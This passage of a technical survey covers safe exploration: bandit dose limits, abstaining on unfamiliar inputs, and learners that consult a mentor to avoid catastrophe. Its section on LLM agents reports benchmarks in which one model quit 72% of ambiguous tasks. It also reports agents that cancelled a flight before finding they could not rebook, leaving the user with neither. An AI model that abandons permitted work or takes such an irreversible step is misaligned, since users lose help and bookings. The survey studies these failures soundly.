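All the methods in the table limit an arm's expected harm. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, object that individual outcomes can still be much worse, especially when stronger actions also have less predictable effects. In their model the player chooses a dose that multiplies both the average harm and the random variation around it. The harm a patient actually suffers must stay below the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A sufficient condition is

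dose effect × (average harm at full dose + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where the dose effect runs from 0 to 1 and κ measures the noise.

Suppose the full dose causes an average harm of 0.5, the limit is also 0.5, κ is 0.3 and δ is 1%. A limit on expected harm allows the full dose, although about half of all patients would exceed 0.5 if the noise is symmetric. The stricter condition allows a dose effect of only about 0.35. The player doesn't know the average harm, so they use a pessimistic estimate. A dose of zero does no harm in this model, so the player always has a safe arm.

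Regret against the best dose that meets the same condition is of order d√T. In experiments, harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a rule that limited only expected harm. But δ applies to each round separately, so with δ = 1% and 10,000 patients, the condition permits 100 violations. It also doesn't limit how bad they are. Like Conservative UCB, the method assumes that extreme noise is very rare.

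### When a few unsafe pulls are acceptable

Strictly safe exploration is impossible when the arms are unrelated, but a player can still try to limit the number of unsafe pulls by randomizing. Pacchiano and colleagues show that a player who only has to keep expected harm below the limit, averaged over the random choice of arm, can pull an untried arm with small probability and the safe arm otherwise. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), an earlier version of their work, gives a regret bound of order √(KT)/(τ − c₀) for K unrelated arms.

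Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, find this unsuitable for clinical trials. Suppose one arm has reward 0.5 and harm 0, another has reward 1 and harm 1, and the limit on expected harm is 0.1. The best randomized policy gives the harmful treatment to 10% of patients indefinitely.

Their alternative is optimistic about both reward and harm. After pulling every arm once, the player computes an upper confidence limit on each arm's reward and a lower one on its harm. Among the arms whose lower limit on harm is within the safety limit, the player pulls the one with the highest upper limit on reward. This rule allows an arm until there is strong evidence that it is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt requires proof of safety first.

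Over n rounds, the expected number of pulls of an unsafe arm is at most about

ln n / max(kl(reward, best safe reward), kl(harm, limit)),

where kl is the divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. The first divergence counts as zero if the unsafe arm has the higher reward. For an equally effective arm with a harm rate of 0.3 and a limit of 0.2, this gives about 330 pulls in 10,000 rounds and 490 in a million. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so a reliable rule can't avoid unsafe pulls when the arms are unrelated.

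They simulated the method with results from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis:

| Dose (mg) | Patients who improved | Patients with infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With infections limited to 21%, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. The main term of the theorem's bound is about 880 unsafe pulls among 50,000 patients, and the simulated rules stayed well within the proved limits. Versions that used Thompson sampling did best. In another simulation of 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic rule made about 550 unsafe pulls, while two rules designed for randomized or cumulative limits made at least 8,000.

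Chen and colleagues argue that slightly more nausea than desired is a reasonable risk for a few patients if it helps to find a good treatment for everyone else. The method suits harms like this, which are mild, temporary and limited to one round, but not deaths or any other harm that can end the game. Suppose the limit is one death in 10,000 patients, and a drug as effective as the best safe one kills one in 1,000. The lower bound implies that a reliable rule would give this drug to roughly 9,800 of the first million patients, about ten of whom would die from it.

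### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

A player who underestimates how sharply rewards can change can certify unsafe arms. In the one-dimensional example, a player who assumes L = 1 certifies the arm at 0.4 because the mean at 0 is 0.5. If the true constant is 2, the mean at 0.4 may be as low as −0.3. Similarly, if the player in a linear bandit assumes that the weights have length at most 1 but their true length is 2, an arm from the initial safe set can cause twice the permitted harm on the first pull.

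Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L is safe but slows exploration. With L = 10, a safety margin of 0.5 at one arm certifies only arms within 0.05 of it. Bounding the RKHS norm involves the same tradeoff. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes exploration overly conservative and too low a bound can make it unsafe.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler and Menn, 2024) identifies this limit as a central obstacle to using SafeOpt in practice. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), numerical experiments with an invalid limit produced significant safety violations, and engineers currently have no way to derive a valid one from what they typically know about a system. The kernel's settings, such as how quickly correlation fades with distance, can also be wrong, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller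 Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations that resulted. Many researchers now fix the settings before they start, but it isn't always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

Fiedler and Menn's solution, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified arm to pull next. To certify arms, the player relies on the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise in any single reading. A reading r at arm x certifies arm y if

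r − E − L × (distance between x and y) ≥ h.

With h = 0, E = 0.1 and L = 1, a reading of 0.7 shows that every arm within a distance of 0.6 is safe. A badly chosen kernel may now slow the search but can't make it unsafe. In simulations, LoSBO was safe and found better arms than existing methods on several kinds of function. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), however, L and E are unknown too, and estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm.

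*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* presents a method that drops the Lipschitz constant and certifies arms as safe directly from the Gaussian process. This leaves one fewer number to guess, but safety depends entirely on the model being right.

Another option is to estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* does. But the simplest curve through a set of points tends to vary less than the true function, so its norm is too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* therefore aims to overestimate the norm, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such a proof needs assumptions about the function, because the data may show no sign of a deep, narrow dip between two tested arms.

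Sudden dangers are the hardest case for all these methods. If the reward can drop by 100 over a distance of 0.01, L must be at least 10,000, and a margin of 0.5 is enough to certify only arms within 0.00005. Some dangers have no milder version. In the earlier example of the modified virus, no experiment similar enough to leaving the virus alone to be safe would show whether it spreads through the air.

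## Declining to act on unfamiliar inputs

A doctor can try 11 mg of a drug before 12 mg, but can't choose which patient comes in next. Most patients may resemble ones the doctor has treated before. For a patient who is very different from those, the usual treatment could do great harm, and it may be best to do nothing.

Liaw and Plaut, whose paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, model this kind of choice. In each round the player receives an input x, a list of n numbers such as a patient's measurements, and has two options:

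- Abstain, for a reward of 0.
- Commit, which means following an existing policy, such as the usual treatment. The mean reward r(x) is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

The player sees the reward, plus some noise, only after committing. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Regret is how much less reward the player gets than someone who knows r and commits only when r(x) is positive.

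The player also knows that committing is good at one familiar input, the origin, so r(0) > 0. The reward is Lipschitz with constant L, so at distance d from the origin it can't be lower than −Ld. Distance therefore measures both how unfamiliar an input is and how much the player could lose by committing. With L = 1, committing at distance 5 loses at most 5, but committing at distance a million could lose a million. These assumptions limit the losses near the origin, so the Heaven or Hell argument doesn't apply there.

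### Two impossibility results

Suppose the player commits in the first round whatever the input is. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, expected regret can be infinite too. For example, let r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. Regret in the first round is then at least L‖x‖ − 1, which has an infinite expectation. Later rounds can't reduce the total, since regret in a round is never negative.

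Distances can have an infinite average even when most of them are small. Half of all draws from the standard Cauchy distribution lie within 1 of zero, but for large R, about 0.64/R of them lie further than R from zero. Draws up to a distance of a million contribute 8.8 to the average distance, those between a million and a trillion contribute another 8.8, and each further millionfold increase in distance adds the same amount.

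UCB and other rules that begin by pulling every arm once commit in this way. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing, or committing with a fixed probability, doesn't help. The player has to consider how unfamiliar the input is.

Caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose every input x lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good world and 1 − L‖x‖ = 1 − LT in a bad one. Abstaining gives 0 in both, so the player can't tell the worlds apart until it first commits. The probability q that the player ever commits is therefore the same in both worlds.

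Expected regret is at least q(LT − 1) in the bad world and (1 − q)T in the good one. With L = 1, these bounds add up to at least T − 1, so the larger of the two expected regrets is at least (T − 1)/2. For any other fixed L, the larger of the two also grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

This second result depends on the player learning nothing by abstaining. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024) studies a player who can accept a fixed loss or a fixed gain in place of an arm's reward and still see what the reward would have been. One of its examples is a researcher who buys insurance before testing a hazardous treatment. With that option, a player facing the two worlds could abstain once, see which one is real, and lose at most about 1.

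### Learning inside a trusted ball

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm limits learning to a ball of radius ln T around the origin. The player divides the space of inputs into cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and keeps the average reward from past commits in each bin. For each new input, the player takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If the input's bin lies entirely outside the ball, abstain.
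2. If the bin's average reward, plus an allowance for error, is below 0, abstain.
3. Otherwise, commit and update the bin's average.

The allowance has two parts. One covers noise and is proportional to √(ln T / k) after k commits in the bin. The other covers variation in r within the bin and equals L√n times the bin's side length. A bin without data has an infinite allowance, so the player always commits on the first input there. Once the player rejects a bin as harmful, it gets no new data from that bin, so it abstains there permanently.

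Suppose each input is a single number, L = 1, T is a million, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The ball then has radius 13.8, and about 2,760 bins of width 0.01 cover it. With the usual constant for normal noise, the noise allowance is 10.6/√k. If the true reward is 1 − |x| and each bin's average is accurate, the player rejects bins at the following speeds.

| Distance from the origin | Reward per commit | Commits before rejection | Total loss in the bin |
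|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 467 | 234 |
| 3 | −2 | 29 | 58 |
| 13 | −12 | 1 | 12 |

Slightly harmful bins need many commits, but each commit loses little. The expected loss from a single commit is at most about L ln T, or 13.8 here, which is small compared with the possible earnings over a million rounds.

### The regret bound

Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that ‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

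where σ² measures the noise. The first term is the regret from learning inside the ball, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it.

The power of T in the first term comes from the choice of bin size. If the bins have sides of length w, the ball contains about 1/wⁿ of them, ignoring logarithms. The player loses at most about 1/w before rejecting a harmful bin, so testing all the bins loses up to 1/wⁿ⁺¹. But the player may never reject a bin whose average reward is close to zero, and can lose about w per round there, or wT in total. Smaller bins increase the first loss and reduce the second. The two are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and each is then T^((n+1)/(n+2)).

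The exponent approaches 1 as inputs become more complex:

| Numbers in each input, n | Exponent | Value of the power for a million rounds | Increase in T needed to cut average regret tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 0.75 | 32,000 | 10,000 times |
| 5 | 0.86 | 139,000 | 10 million times |
| 10 | 0.92 | 316,000 | a million million times |

The table leaves out the logarithmic factor, which is large. Always abstaining gives a regret of at most T, so a bound above T is uninformative. If L, σ and the constant hidden in the bound are all 1, the first term falls below T only after about 520 million rounds when n = 1, and after about 10³⁹⁴ rounds when n = 10. The theorem proves that average regret eventually goes to zero, but it gives no useful bound at realistic horizons unless inputs are very simple.

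The size of the second term depends on how often very unfamiliar inputs arrive. Each abstention outside the ball gives up a reward of at most 1. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs outside the ball shrinks as T grows, so the term is sublinear. How fast it shrinks depends on the distribution's tails:

| Distribution of distances | Growth of the second term | Value for a million rounds |
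|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs with variance 5 | Goes to zero | 0.0006 |
| Exponential, with a chance of e^(−R/2) of exceeding R | √T | 1,000 |
| Cauchy inputs | T/ln T | 46,000 |

With Cauchy inputs, 4.6% fall outside the ball when T is a million. Squaring the number of rounds only halves that share.

A player who knows that large distances are this common can use a ball whose radius is a small power of T, though this helps little until T is very large. For a million rounds, T^0.2 is about 16 and ln T is about 14, but for a trillion rounds they are about 251 and 28. A larger ball also exposes the player to larger losses.

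### Simulations with normal and Cauchy inputs

Liaw and Plaut simulated single-number inputs drawn from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or the standard Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing on input x was either 1 for every x or 1 − |x|, plus normal noise with variance 1. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB, a standard rule that applies UCB to bins of inputs without regard to distance. They ran each rule ten times for horizons of up to 500,000 rounds.

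The expected regret of the two fixed policies follows from this design. The table gives it for 500,000 rounds, along with how well the two learning rules did.

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB | Liaw and Plaut's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| 1 | Cauchy | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| 1 − \|x\| | Normal | 480,000 | 88,000 | Good | Good |
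| 1 − \|x\| | Cauchy | Infinite | 140,000 | Very poor | Good |

Lipschitz UCB fails only when distant inputs are both harmful and common enough to matter. Among 500,000 inputs, the furthest is typically about 11 from the origin if the inputs are normally distributed, and about 460,000 if they follow a Cauchy distribution. Even reckless exploration therefore does limited damage in the normal case. In the Cauchy case, with reward 1 − |x|, committing once at the furthest input loses more than three times as much as abstaining in every round.

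Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs loses reward when committing is always good. With Cauchy inputs, about 4.8% lie outside the ball at this horizon, and abstaining on them gives up about 24,000 in reward.

These simulations are simple illustrations, with one-dimensional inputs and a player who knows the constants. Liaw and Plaut wanted to include a risk-sensitive bandit rule but found none that allowed a fair comparison. The results therefore show that the algorithm beats a reckless rule, but not how it compares with other cautious rules.

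### What the player still risks

Inside the ball, the player commits until the data show harm, whereas a SafeOpt player pulls an arm only after proving that it is safe. Liaw and Plaut's theorem therefore limits regret but does not rule out harm.

The difference is large in the earlier example with reward 1 − |x|. In a rough calculation with a million Cauchy inputs, the algorithm commits on about 150,000 harmful ones, most of them near the boundary where the reward turns negative. These commits lose around 100,000 in total. Always abstaining would do no harm but would give up about 280,000 in reward, so the algorithm clearly has lower regret. But regret again lets some patients' gains offset the harm to others.

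Whether the largest loss inside the ball is tolerable also depends on L. If L is 1,000 and the horizon is a million rounds, a single commit can lose almost 14,000. That loss is too small to make regret linear, but it could still bankrupt a company or kill a patient.

The algorithm requires the player to know L, σ² and T. A player who doesn't know T can guess a horizon and restart with double the guess whenever it runs out. Liaw and Plaut leave open the case where L and σ² are unknown. Underestimating L doesn't enlarge the ball, but losses inside it can be greater than the player expects. If the reward drops suddenly at a distance of 0.5, the player will commit there without any warning of the drop.

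The proof also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A policy tested on one hospital's patients might later be applied to a very different population. If the new inputs lie outside the ball, the player abstains and may lose reward in every round. If they fall in bins inside the ball that the player has never tested, the player commits.

Losses in this model are irreparable only for a given horizon, so Liaw and Plaut suggest studying traps instead.

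They also point out that the algorithm wastes information. Since the reward is Lipschitz, the result of a commit in one bin is evidence about neighbouring bins, and good results near the edge of the ball could justify expanding it. A player who did this would explore much as SafeOpt does, but would have to wait for suitable inputs to arrive.

Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is a harder problem in practice. The model assumes that distance from a known point is a good measure of unfamiliarity. According to Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in image classification, but less so for agents that act in the world.

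### Abstaining from predictions

The idea of declining to answer is much older than this model. In 1957, C. K. Chow began the study of classifiers that can abstain for a fixed penalty instead of risking a mistake. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues gave the first guarantees for broad classes of prediction rules when test inputs can be completely different from the training examples, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020).

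Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, combine this setting with Chow's fixed cost. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs α. The true rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The player sees n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, then abstains so as to minimize the worst loss under any rule that fits the training data. The expected loss per test input is at most

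α × (distance between the training and test distributions) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 10% of test inputs come from a region absent from the training data, α is 0.2, d is 10 and n is 100,000, then the bound is 0.02 + 0.004. Like the second term of Liaw and Plaut's bound, the first term here is the penalty for abstaining times a measure of how common unfamiliar inputs are.

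*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a version in which inputs are drawn independently and arrive one at a time, but an adversary can insert any number of unusual ones. The player is penalized for every mistake, but is penalized for abstaining only when the input is ordinary.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found essentially the best possible guarantees. When the player knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, their method tracks how much uncertainty remains among the rules that fit the labels so far. If a lot of uncertainty would remain whichever answer were correct, the player abstains. Otherwise, the player gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty if correct. A mistake then reduces the uncertainty by a constant factor, which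 limits the number of mistakes. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the player makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions.

When the player doesn't know the distribution and the adversary chooses the inserted inputs in advance, the best balance is about √(dT) of each, or 3,200 in the same example. This holds even if the player never sees the correct label after abstaining, as in Liaw and Plaut's model. The method doesn't assume that all inputs are independent, but it learns from mistakes that each carry a loss of 1, so it offers no protection if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

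### AI agents that can quit

Agents based on large language models can also abstain, by refusing a task or asking for clarification before they act. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as sending bitcoin to a saved address when the user's note lists two. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

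Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by about 0.17. Telling them they must quit when they could not rule out harm raised it by 0.39, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B almost never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

The scoring makes quitting seem to have little downside, because an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task can earn full marks for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. The benchmark also consists of tasks designed to be risky, so it can't measure how often the same instruction would make agents abandon harmless tasks.

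*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents decline to act when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. Among 17 models available in spring 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models' ability to complete tasks was largely unrelated to their ability to decline them.

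Some agents recognized the problem only after an irreversible step. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that they could not rebook. This left the user with neither flight. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the player always decides before committing, but an agent on a multi-step task must also recognize which step commits it.

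## Asking a mentor before acting

A doctor who declines to treat an unfamiliar patient does no harm but learns nothing that would help the next one. If the doctor calls a senior colleague instead, the patient gets treated and the doctor learns what to do with similar patients. Plaut and colleagues (ICML 2025) study when this kind of help is enough to avoid catastrophe.

In each round the player sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If the player asks, the mentor shows the action they would take, and the player takes it. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the player's chance of surviving the whole game, even if the dangers in different rounds are related. The player never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a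 catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may not be the best one.

### Why sublinear regret is too weak

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the player runs a 1/T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds. The average risk per round goes to zero as T grows, but the risks still sum to 1, and the player survives all T rounds with probability (1 − 1/T)ᵀ, which is about 37% when T is large. Sublinear regret also allows much higher risks, such as 1/√T per round. The average still goes to zero, but with T equal to one million, the chance of surviving every round is about e^(−1000).

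Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, where the total added risk goes to zero as the horizon T grows. The total is lower in longer games because a player who knows T can be more careful from the first round, but it doesn't fall during a game.

They define regret as

ln(mentor's chance of survival) − ln(player's chance of survival),

averaged over the randomness in the game. A regret of 0.01 means that the player is about 99% as likely to survive as the mentor. The plain difference between the two chances would be a poor measure when the mentor is fallible. A mentor who runs a 0.1% risk per round has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, so even a player who was certain to fail would be less than 0.005 percentage points behind.

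Plaut and colleagues also give results for the sum of payoffs, where regret is the total added risk. The two measures are nearly equal when every risk is small.

### Local generalization

To ask less often, the player has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a at input x, and π(x) the mentor's action there. Local generalization is the assumption that, for any two inputs x and x′,

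|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If a radiologist ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

Local generalization differs from ordinary Lipschitz continuity in that it compares two actions at the same input rather than one action at two inputs. If payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L and the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization holds with constant 2L. At x′, the mentor's action π(x′) is at least as safe as π(x). Moving from x′ to x changes each action's payoff by at most L times the distance between the inputs, so at x, the payoff of π(x′) is at most 2L times that distance below the payoff of π(x).

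In general, neither Lipschitz payoffs nor local generalization implies the other. If every action suddenly becomes more dangerous beyond some point, payoffs are not Lipschitz, but local generalization still holds because the choice of action makes no difference. Conversely, if payoffs don't depend on the input at all, they are perfectly smooth, but copying the mentor is unreliable if the mentor takes a safe action at one input and a dangerous one right beside it. Local generalization is therefore partly an assumption that the mentor acts consistently.

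Plaut and colleagues prove that a player who rarely asks the mentor needs some such assumption. In their example, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes a special action only within one short interval, whose location the player doesn't know. Any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. A player who asks few questions will probably make a fatal mistake before finding the interval.

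### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, the player can fail if the mentor's policy has no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the expected number of questions is at most Q, then worst-case regret is at least of order

L√(T/(Q + 1)).

If Q grows more slowly than T, this has no upper limit, and the player's worst-case chance of survival goes to zero even when the mentor never takes a risk.

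The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly dangerous. The dangerous action's risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, the most that local generalization permits. The player learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's answer in one.

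With L = 1, a million rounds and 100 questions, the proof uses 10,000 sections. The player has to guess in at least 99% of them and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so half a million of them add up to 12.5, and the chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million. The proof needs an intermediate number of sections because with 100, the player could ask about each one, and with a million, each wrong guess would add so little risk that the total would be only about 1/8.

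### When the player asks

The player can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, which appeared in the work on abstaining from predictions. Another is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make when the learner sees the right answer after every round.

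The class of mentors who operate whenever a single measurement exceeds some cut-off has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can always pick a measurement between the highest known "don't operate" and the lowest known "operate", then declare the learner's answer wrong.

Plaut and colleagues' method works if the Littlestone dimension is finite, even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely. It also works if only the VC dimension is finite, provided the inputs are smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

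The player begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and gives them all equal weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
2. With a small probability p, ask the mentor regardless of the input, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Find the nearest recorded input at which the mentor took the recommended action. If none lies within a distance r, ask the mentor (unless step 2 already led to a question) and record the answer. Otherwise, if the player hasn't asked, take the recommended action.

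The player learns to predict the mentor in step 2, and step 3 limits the harm when a prediction is wrong. Step 3 allows a wrong action only if the mentor took the same action at some input within r of the current one. Local generalization then implies that the action adds a risk of at most L × r.

The player asks less often in longer games for three reasons. First, it chooses a smaller p. Second, when step 3 triggers a question even though the recommendation was right, the new input is more than r from every recorded input with the same answer, and a bounded region can hold only a limited number of such inputs. Third, step 3 can also trigger a question when the recommendation was wrong, but wrong recommendations become a smaller share of rounds as the player learns.

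### Regret and the number of questions

The settings depend on one number ε, with r = ε^(1/n) and p = 1/√(εT). Up to logarithms and constants, the player makes about Tε mistakes, each adding at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk. The player asks roughly √(T/ε) + Tε + 1/ε questions. A smaller ε therefore lowers the risk but requires more questions. For both regret and the share of rounds with questions to go to zero, ε must shrink faster than T^(−n/(n+1)) but more slowly than 1/T.

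Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which lies between these limits. For a class of dimension d, regret for the sum of payoffs is then at most of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T,

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) ln T + average of Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. For the product of payoffs, the regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/m, where m is the lowest payoff the mentor's actions ever have. This hardly matters if the mentor is nearly always safe. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, σ drops out of both bounds.

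The player has to know T and the policy class, but not L or σ. The inputs don't have to stay within a fixed boundary, but the bound on questions is useless if the average of Dⁿ is infinite, as it is for Cauchy inputs.

If measurements in the cut-off example are uniform between 0 and 1, the mentor is perfectly safe, L = 1 and there are a million rounds, then p is 0.1 and r is 0.0001. With these values, the proof gives at most about 1,400 wrong recommendations, which add a total risk of at most 0.14. The player therefore has at least an 87% chance of survival and asks in at most about 12% of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the guaranteed chance of survival rises to 99.8%, and the share of rounds in which the player asks falls to about 1%.

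These rates get much worse as inputs become more complex. The random questions in step 2 alone require the following:

| Numbers in each input, n | Share of a million rounds with a random question | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 5 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

Computation is another obstacle, because the player has to keep a weight for every policy on the list. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the list in the theorem can contain about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues hope to adapt faster methods from ordinary online learning.

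When inputs are single numbers, a simpler method works without a list. The player divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval, and repeats that answer for later inputs there. When an interval has received many inputs, the player splits it in two and asks again where necessary. In the cut-off example, the player can keep the total added risk over a million rounds below 0.004 by asking in at most 16% of them.

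This holds even if an adversary chooses every measurement. The adversary can then force any learner to keep making mistakes, but the mistakes happen in ever shorter intervals, where local generalization makes them less dangerous. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against an adversary.

### Actions with lasting effects

In the model so far, catastrophe is the only lasting effect an action can have. In a follow-up published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues let actions change the state of the world, which can lead the player into a trap. The player now wants reward as well as safety. Regret compares the player's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so a player who falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps losing reward in every later round.

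Local generalization now applies to the next state. If the player copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probability of any set of next states can change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The method is almost the same as before, and the proof shows why subconstant regret matters. One wrong action can change the rest of the game and lose the player up to 1 in every remaining round. If the total added chance of this is R, the expected loss is about R × T. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound of (T + 1)R, which is linear in T when R is constant, such as the total of 1 in the earlier example, and sublinear only if R goes to zero.

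Both regret and the number of questions are then of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first sublinear regret bound for worlds with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, but acknowledge that it is barely sublinear when n is large. With ten numbers per state and a million rounds, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) is about 530,000, before multiplying by the other factors. Much of the difficulty comes from having to ask about every region of the state space, so they suggest giving the player a set of past examples at the start.

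A learner can also judge whether an input is familiar by checking whether it lies between known ones. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who must sort questions into categories, either by guessing or by paying an expert. The player represents each question as a list of d numbers and draws the smallest convex region around the expert's examples of each category. The player sends any question outside all these regions to the expert.

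Regret grows only as (ln T)ᵈ, but the horizon T must be at least exponential in d. For a million rounds, (ln T)ᵈ is 191 when d is 2 and about 250 billion when d is 10. A wrong guess causes only a limited loss in this model, so the result concerns the penalty for asking an expert, not catastrophe.

### Bayesian players with an advisor

Plaut and colleagues' player can at best expect to do about as well as the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how a player can do better than the mentor, called an advisor there, by starting with a prior. The prior gives equal probability to each of N hypotheses, where N is finite, and each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. There are also finitely many states and actions.

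The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis. In every state, a sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some q. It can otherwise perform poorly. In an ordinary bandit problem, where no arm is a trap, an advisor that picks arms at random is sane if q is small enough. Always following such an advisor would give linear regret, so the player also has to learn which of the advisor's possible actions is best.

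The player divides the game into intervals and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis from current beliefs and plan to follow its best policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that remains. If so, it can't be a trap, and the player takes it. If not, the advisor chooses the action for that round.
3. Update beliefs from the advisor's actions and the resulting states, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

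If the player discards the hypothesis it is following, then until the next interval it takes only actions that pass the check, and it lets the advisor choose when no action passes.

Suppose the player delegates when hypothesis A recommends an action that the advisor would never take under hypothesis B. If A is true, the advisor takes that action with probability above q in each such round, and seeing it once rules out B. If A is true and q is 0.1, the chance that the advisor never takes it in 50 such rounds is less than 0.6%, so a long run without the action is strong evidence against A. Either way, the player soon has less need to delegate.

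Kosoy uses a discount factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon H. Regret is of order H^(3/4), out of a possible total of H, and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million rounds, H^(3/4) is a million and H^(1/4) is 100. But the regret bound also has a factor that grows faster than N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, two actions and q = 0.1, the bound gives no useful limit for horizons below about 55 trillion rounds, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1.

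Plaut and colleagues object that Bayesian methods need a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a practical way to update beliefs. A short list of hypotheses makes updating easy but is unlikely to include the truth. Their method needs no hypotheses about the world but does need a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. This requirement is weaker when the mentor's policy is simple and the world is complex.

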